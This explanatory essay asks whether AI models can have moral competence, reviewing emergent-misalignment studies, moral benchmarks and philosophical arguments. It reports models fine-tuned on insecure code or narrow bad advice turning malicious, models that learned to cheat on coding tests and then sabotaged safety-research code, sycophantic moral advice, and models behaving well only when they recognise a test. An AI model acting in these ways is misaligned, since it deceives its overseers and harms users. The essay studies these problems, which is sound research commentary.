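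### Bad habits that spread

Training a language model on one kind of bad conduct can make it behave badly in other ways. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples did not discuss morality. Afterwards, the model sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to users who asked harmless questions. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a few selected questions and about 6% on a wider set. The original GPT-4o almost never did.

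Flawed code was not enough to cause this. In a comparison experiment, the training examples contained the same kind of insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples did not become malicious. Unlike the first model, it had not been trained to betray the user.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. Some of the models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time, while 99% of their answers remained coherent.

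In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI traced part of the cause to a pattern of activity inside the models that was strongest when a model read the words of morally dubious characters. Training on bad advice made the pattern more active. Models behaved worse when the researchers strengthened it and better when they weakened it. Training on a few hundred examples of good conduct undid most of the damage.

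It seems the models learned what sort of character would act as the examples did, and then behaved like that character in other situations. Railton thinks people make a similar inference when they distrust someone who would push a man off a footbridge. Pretraining prepares a model for this, because predicting what a character will say next often depends on inferring what kind of person the character is.

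This could also explain why misconduct spread so easily while Kutasov's first examples of good conduct did not. Suppose a malicious assistant would secretly add a flaw to a program half the time, and a decent one only 1% of the time. The malicious assistant is then 50 times as likely to add a flaw, so each flawed program is strong evidence of malice. But if a decent assistant refrains from blackmail 99% of the time, and one that never thinks of blackmail refrains 100% of the time, an example of an AI refraining reveals almost nothing about its character unless the AI also explains its reasons. This account fits both results, but the numbers are invented and nobody has tested it directly.

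One study supports the idea that the meaning of an act matters more than the act itself. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let models learn to cheat on programming tasks by fooling the automatic tests. The models then also misbehaved in other ways, sometimes sabotaging code meant for safety research. Ordinary safety training made them behave well in conversation but not always when they worked independently. When the researchers told models during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, the models still learned to cheat, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

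These experiments suggest that a model's skills and character share some mechanisms, since training on a technical task can change how the model treats people. This supports the continuum thesis as a claim about mechanisms. The experiments do not suggest that greater skill brings better character. A little further training can make the same pretrained model helpful or malicious, and it can remain coherent either way, as the orthogonality thesis would allow.

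A model's values might also affect how well it uses its skills. For example, it might do worse work on tasks it has ethical doubts about.

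## How can moral competence be told apart from imitation?

Suppose a man asks a language model whether he may read his teenage daughter's diary, and it tells him not to. It may have answered this way because of her interest in privacy, or it may have reproduced what advice columns usually say about diaries, or inferred from his wording that he hoped to hear "no". *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes how training on human preferences has led models to favor answers that appeal to evaluators over truthful ones.

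A single answer cannot show which explanation is right, but the explanations predict different answers when the case changes. If the daughter has hinted that she may hurt herself, a model that responds to reasons should reconsider. A model that copies should do badly on cases unlike anything in its training text. A model that gives users the answers they like should change its advice once the man says he wants to read the diary.

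Julia Haas and colleagues, who published a plan for testing language models in *Nature* in 2026, start from Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that *competence* is a speaker's knowledge and *performance* is how the speaker uses it. May, one of Haas's co-authors, told the university news site UAB Reporter (2026) that a model performs well if its answers are morally appropriate, but is competent only if they are based on morally relevant considerations.

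### Why human tests do not transfer

*Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* gave ChatGPT a test that the psychologist Georg Lind based on Kohlberg's stages. The test has two dilemmas, one about a doctor and one about workers, with 12 statements on each. People taking it have usually not seen it before, but a language model may have read the dilemmas and many discussions of them. May adds that psychologists designed such tests to reveal human biases and errors, while models have weaknesses of their own.

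The Moral Turing Test checks whether a machine's moral evaluations can be told apart from people's, so it is a poor measure of their quality. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, participants rated a model's moral evaluations as better than those written by people, but the model failed because participants could still tell which evaluations were the model's. A machine could also pass by copying human faults.

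When people judge each other, they care about intentions. Someone who volunteers at a charity only to impress a date does some good, yet people tend to think this is worse than not volunteering at all. In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Yiran Mao, Madeline Reinecke and colleagues point out that most AI systems have no identifiable part that corresponds to an intention. Asking the system for its reasons would not settle the matter. The volunteer might lie or not know his own motives, and language models' stated reasons do not always match their choices.

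Mao and colleagues therefore borrowed methods from research on infants and animals, which cannot explain themselves either. For example, an experimenter can measure how much a rat wants food by requiring 2 responses for the first reward, then 4, 8 and 16, and seeing when the rat gives up.

### Helping when it costs more

If the date moves to another charity and the volunteer leaves too, he was probably there for the date. Mao and colleagues reason that someone who helps for a moral reason should be less sensitive to rising costs than someone who helps for another reason, although everyone gives up eventually. They tried this out on two simulated agents that gather fruit:

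- The *tall agent* can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and can eat all of it. It cannot tell red fruit from yellow.
- The *short agent* can eat only yellow fruit and cannot reach the trees. Even at a shrub, only 30% of its attempts to pick fruit succeed.

The tall agent helps when it picks a yellow fruit that the short agent has tried and failed to get, and drops it for the short agent to eat. In most versions, a desert with no food separates the yellow fruit from the red fruit, which the tall agent can live on. A wider desert makes the tall agent go longer without food when it crosses to help.

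The short agent's reward depends only on what it eats. The tall agent's reward is

r′ = r − β × max(own recent intake − short agent's recent intake, 0)

Here r is the reward for what the agent has just eaten, and recent intake is a running total in which older meals count for less. If the totals are 4 and 1, an agent with β = 0.75 loses 2.25 units, while one with β = 0.25 loses 0.75.

Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, with β set at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, on deserts up to 15 squares wide. They used a general learning method with no moral component. After training ended, they tested the agents on deserts up to 20 squares wide, including widths the agents had not encountered before. The agents could still adapt by tracking their current situation in short-term memory. As the desert widened, the agent with the highest β kept helping the most, the middle one helped less, and the one with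 the lowest β stopped helping altogether.

The test ranked the agents in the order expected from their rewards, which is some evidence that the method works. But Mao and colleagues say they cannot yet conclude anything about the agents' moral cognition. An agent might keep helping only because it is slow to change its behavior, like a rat that keeps pressing a lever after it is full. To rule this out, their method also tests whether the agent responds sensibly to rising costs in a morally neutral task, but they have not run that part. They suspect the tall agents would behave much the same without the short agent.

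A learned habit could pass the part they ran, and a narrow enough habit might pass both parts. For example, a man trained from childhood to hold doors open may do so even when it is very inconvenient, yet compare prices carefully when he shops. Researchers could detect such a habit by removing the reason for helping instead of making helping more burdensome. An agent that cared about the short agent's welfare should stop bringing it fruit once it had plenty. Similarly, the toddlers Warneken and Tomasello studied seldom picked up a peg that the adult had thrown down on purpose.

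The reward formula also penalizes the tall agent for being ahead, which is not quite the same as rewarding it when the short agent eats, because the tall agent could close the gap by eating less itself.

### Trolleys and ranked norms

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents follow a ranked list of moral norms while trying to reach a goal. Its 98 simulated dilemmas are mostly variations on the trolley problem. In one, a trolley is about to kill five people. The agent can do nothing, pull a lever so that the trolley kills three others instead, or push one person in front of it.

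Each norm gets a score M between 0 and 1. For minimising deaths, M is 1 minus the number of deaths divided by five. For the norm against harming someone by pushing, M is 0 if the agent does so and 1 if it does not. The overall score gives the higher-ranked norm 200 times the weight of the other:

score = (200 × M of higher norm + M of lower norm) / 201

The formula gives these scores:

| Choice | Deaths | Score if not pushing ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
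|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the person | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

This method measures what an agent does over a series of moves, unlike a questionnaire, and separates moral conduct from success at the task. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal did badly. In the classic lever case, with human deaths ranked first, such an agent scored 0.04, while one that moved at random scored 0.30. An agent that also lost reward for breaking the norms scored 0.94.

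The best agents had therefore trained on the same norms the test measures. Their scores show that a training method can teach an agent a given ranking, but not that the ranking is right or that the agent understands the reasons for it. In one scenario the random agent scored 0.955, perhaps because it seldom pushes anyone into a trolley's path. Rosen and colleagues also acknowledge that a strict ranking cannot represent dilemmas in which two norms are equally strong.

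### Changing what should not matter

Haas and colleagues propose testing language models with new questions, each in many versions. Some changes should affect the answer. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it keeps a surprise party secret. Other changes should make no difference, such as whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. The wording and format should vary too, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. Haas and colleagues also think different cultures may need their own tests, since what counts as appropriate varies between them.

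*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, including Haas, 2026) puts part of this into practice. The researchers turned 200 dilemmas, each with one consideration for an action and one against, into 48,000 simulated conversations with four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro also rated all four models' final advice, including its own, from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"). Its ratings exactly matched those of human raters 86% of the time.

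| What changed | Should it matter? | Effect on the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The user talked about the weather | No | None |
| The user added a relevant fact | Yes | Shifts of up to 0.66 points on average in everyday dilemmas |
| The user said which option he or she favoured | No | Average shifts of 0.04 to 0.13 points towards the user in three models; no significant shift in Claude |
| The two considerations came in a different order | No | Reversed in 13% to 22% of cases |
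| The considerations came in one message or two | No | Reversed in 10% to 24% of cases |

A relevant fact might be that someone who wants to expose a resort's unethical practices has no internet connection and is leaving in two hours. When the considerations came in separate messages, the later one had more influence. The models also tended to give reasons that supported the user's view, which Tennant and colleagues call *moral deliberative sycophancy*. An evaluator who assesses only one answer could mistake such a rationalisation for good reasoning.

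This test goes beyond matching human answers because the researchers do not need to know the right answer, only to agree on what should make no difference to it. A model with consistently terrible values could therefore do well. It can also be hard to tell firmness from rigidity. In dilemmas about risky actions by AI systems, Claude's answers hardly changed when it was given a new reason to act, which might be wise caution or a failure to take the reason into account. A user's preference is also not always irrelevant, because a friend advising on a personal decision might reasonably consider it.

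In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues hid the morally relevant features of a situation among irrelevant details, and several models then did significantly worse than people. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) propose that future tests use unfiltered streams of information, so that a model has to detect a moral problem without being told it is there.

People are inconsistent too. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease example, new wording reversed their choices. If inconsistency ruled out moral competence, few adults would have it. Comparing people and models in the same conversations would be more useful, but Tennant and colleagues did not do this.

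May does not believe that current models have moral competence, although he thinks future ones might. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* suggests that current models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. Both could be right, because a model can reason better than most people and still be too easily swayed to be morally competent.

### When a model knows it is in a test

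A language model may behave well if it recognises a test, just as the cousin who understands right and wrong but does not care will behave well while his parents are watching. Tennant and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models they tested, can recognise tests. Their test conversations might be easy to recognise, since the user follows a script and the dilemmas come from a published collection.

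Suppose a model that cares about people acts well 99% of the time, and one that aims only for a good score acts well in 95% of obvious tests. Good conduct in an obvious test then favours the first explanation by only about 1.04 to 1 (0.99/0.95). If the second model acts well just half the time when a situation appears real and unmonitored, good conduct there favours the first explanation by almost 2 to 1. These numbers are invented, but they show why a long record of good results on obvious tests may be weak evidence that a model cares about people.

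A model's awareness that it is being tested affects some results more than others. A model that suspects a test of sycophancy could resist the user's opinion only during the test. Consistency across different orders would be harder to fake, because the model sees only one version of each conversation. Bad results are still informative, since a model that reverses its advice even when it suspects a test is unlikely to be steadier elsewhere. The simulated fruit-pickers do not raise this problem, because they never learned what a test is.

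### Does a moral agent have to feel?

Some philosophers think no test of behaviour could distinguish moral competence from imitation. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines creatures that act exactly as we do but feel nothing. They would donate to charity and apologise without guilt or empathy. Véliz argues that nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt pain. She also thinks that beings that cannot feel cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons. If a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping, she thinks it is following an instruction, because the person's aching arms do not matter to it.

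One reply is that values are defined by what they do. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) describe a woman in a bookshop who could easily steal a book she cannot afford. Because she is honest, she ranks stealing below leaving without the book, and acts accordingly. On this view, a machine whose choices depend on such a ranking can have the value of honesty, whatever it feels. Véliz would say that this is just a list of priorities with numbers attached. The disagreement is about whether caring is a role in decision-making or a feeling that accompanies it, and better behaviour from machines cannot settle that.

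Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, offers the most developed case that feelings are unnecessary. She defines a moral agent as one that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible, and argues that each of the main abilities this requires could exist without conscious experience:

- *Action* requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, or want a marker to write on a whiteboard, without any particular feeling.
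- *Moral concepts* require the ability to use ideas such as wrongness and equality in sophisticated ways, including telling moral norms from conventional ones.
- *Responsiveness to moral reasons* and *moral understanding* do not require feelings either, in her view.

Pain is the hardest concept for her account. People who have never had a migraine can learn from others how bad it is and take care not to cause one, but they have felt other pains, while an unconscious machine would have felt none. People with psychopathy judge right and wrong almost normally but show little concern, which suggests that feelings matter more for motivation than for judgement. A machine might be motivated in some other way.

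Semler (2025) argues in *On Artificial Moral Agency* that existing AI systems are not moral agents because they lack beliefs, desires, intentions, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. She therefore thinks it is wrong to hand moral decisions over to them, even if their outputs are accurate, because this replaces moral action with mere behaviour. She adds that even a moral agent could not fill every role in a moral community if it lacked consciousness.

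Her own approach allows the reply that experiments can provide evidence of these abilities if they depend on how a system works. The models that Tennant and colleagues tested changed their advice when they received relevant facts, and Yu and colleagues found internal representations of care that influence models' answers. These findings suggest at least some responsiveness to moral reasons, though the effects of order suggest that it is unreliable.

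### Learning without a shared life

Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, follows philosophers such as John McDowell and Martha Nussbaum in thinking that no set of rules can capture moral competence, which depends on sensitivity to the details of each situation. People develop this sensitivity partly from examples, but any set of examples fits many patterns, as with the girl told off for dropping litter. In Graff's view, people learn the right lesson because they share a *form of life*, Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for, roughly, the activities and reactions that people have in common. A machine that does not share these might learn the wrong lesson. Graff concludes that machines are unlikely to achieve full moral competence, but might manage in limited areas of public morality where sensitivity matters less.

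The best reply is that language models learn from a record of human life that includes people's arguments, apologies and complaints. Whether this is enough is partly an empirical question, and the evidence so far is mixed. Models learned a lesson nobody intended from insecure code, but a useful one from ethical advice. People who share a form of life can also learn the wrong lesson together, as slaveholders' children did.

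According to Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff*, Graff's later thesis emphasises that members of a moral community hold one another responsible, and that AI systems are not fully part of one. Engineers can retrain a model that gives bad advice, but retraining does not make it answer for what it did, which is a good reason to keep a person accountable for important decisions. The model's advice may still be good, because advice can be reliable even when its source cannot be held responsible, as with a doctor's reference book.

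### The halting problem

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, argues from mathematics that machines which learn moral principles from experience cannot be moral agents. He relies on Turing's *halting problem*, the problem of predicting whether a computer program will ever finish. No program can solve it for all programs:

1. Suppose a checker could correctly predict whether any program would finish.
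2. Someone could then write a contrary program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite. If the checker predicts that it will finish, it runs for ever. If the checker predicts that it will run for ever, it stops.
3. The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so no such checker can exist.

Passamonti applies this to a "Moral Checking Machine" and to a military drone that must decide whether to attack a target surrounded by human shields. No one could guarantee in advance that the drone's moral reasoning would ever reach a decision, but he assumes a human operator would always decide.

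Turing's proof rules out a checker that works for *every* program, but engineers can easily prove that particular programs will finish. They could give the drone ten seconds to decide and have it hold fire if it hasn't. Passamonti could object that the drone would then hold fire because its time had run out, not for a moral reason. But its designers could have a good moral reason for that rule, and every finite agent has to stop thinking at some point. Nor has anyone proved that human deliberation always ends, and a human operator can also hesitate until it is too late.

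### A child who learned by imitation

A small girl is also imitating when she says sorry because her parents do. If imitation ruled out moral competence, hardly anyone could acquire it, since children get most of their moral vocabulary from other people. Véliz accepts that an adult who distrusts her own convictions and imitates others is still a moral agent, although a less admirable one. Véliz objects to counting machines as moral agents because they do not feel, and this objection does not apply to the girl, who knows what it is like to be hurt.

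If the girl's thinking is a kind of computation, the halting problem applies to her as much as to a machine. Turing's proof does not show that her thinking is anything else, so Passamonti would need a separate argument for that. Graff's objection applies less strongly to her. She can misread an example, like the child who thought people bow to anyone bigger, but she shares the needs and reactions of the people who correct her.

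Semler says toddlers can act but are not yet moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. Parents do not hold a toddler fully responsible either, but they start asking her to explain herself and make amends before she can do it well, and this is part of how she learns.

Parents also have a reason for confidence that engineers lack. Most people who began by copying apologies came to mean them, and the girl's brain is much like theirs. Language models have no such track record, so their early good behaviour is weaker evidence of how they will turn out.
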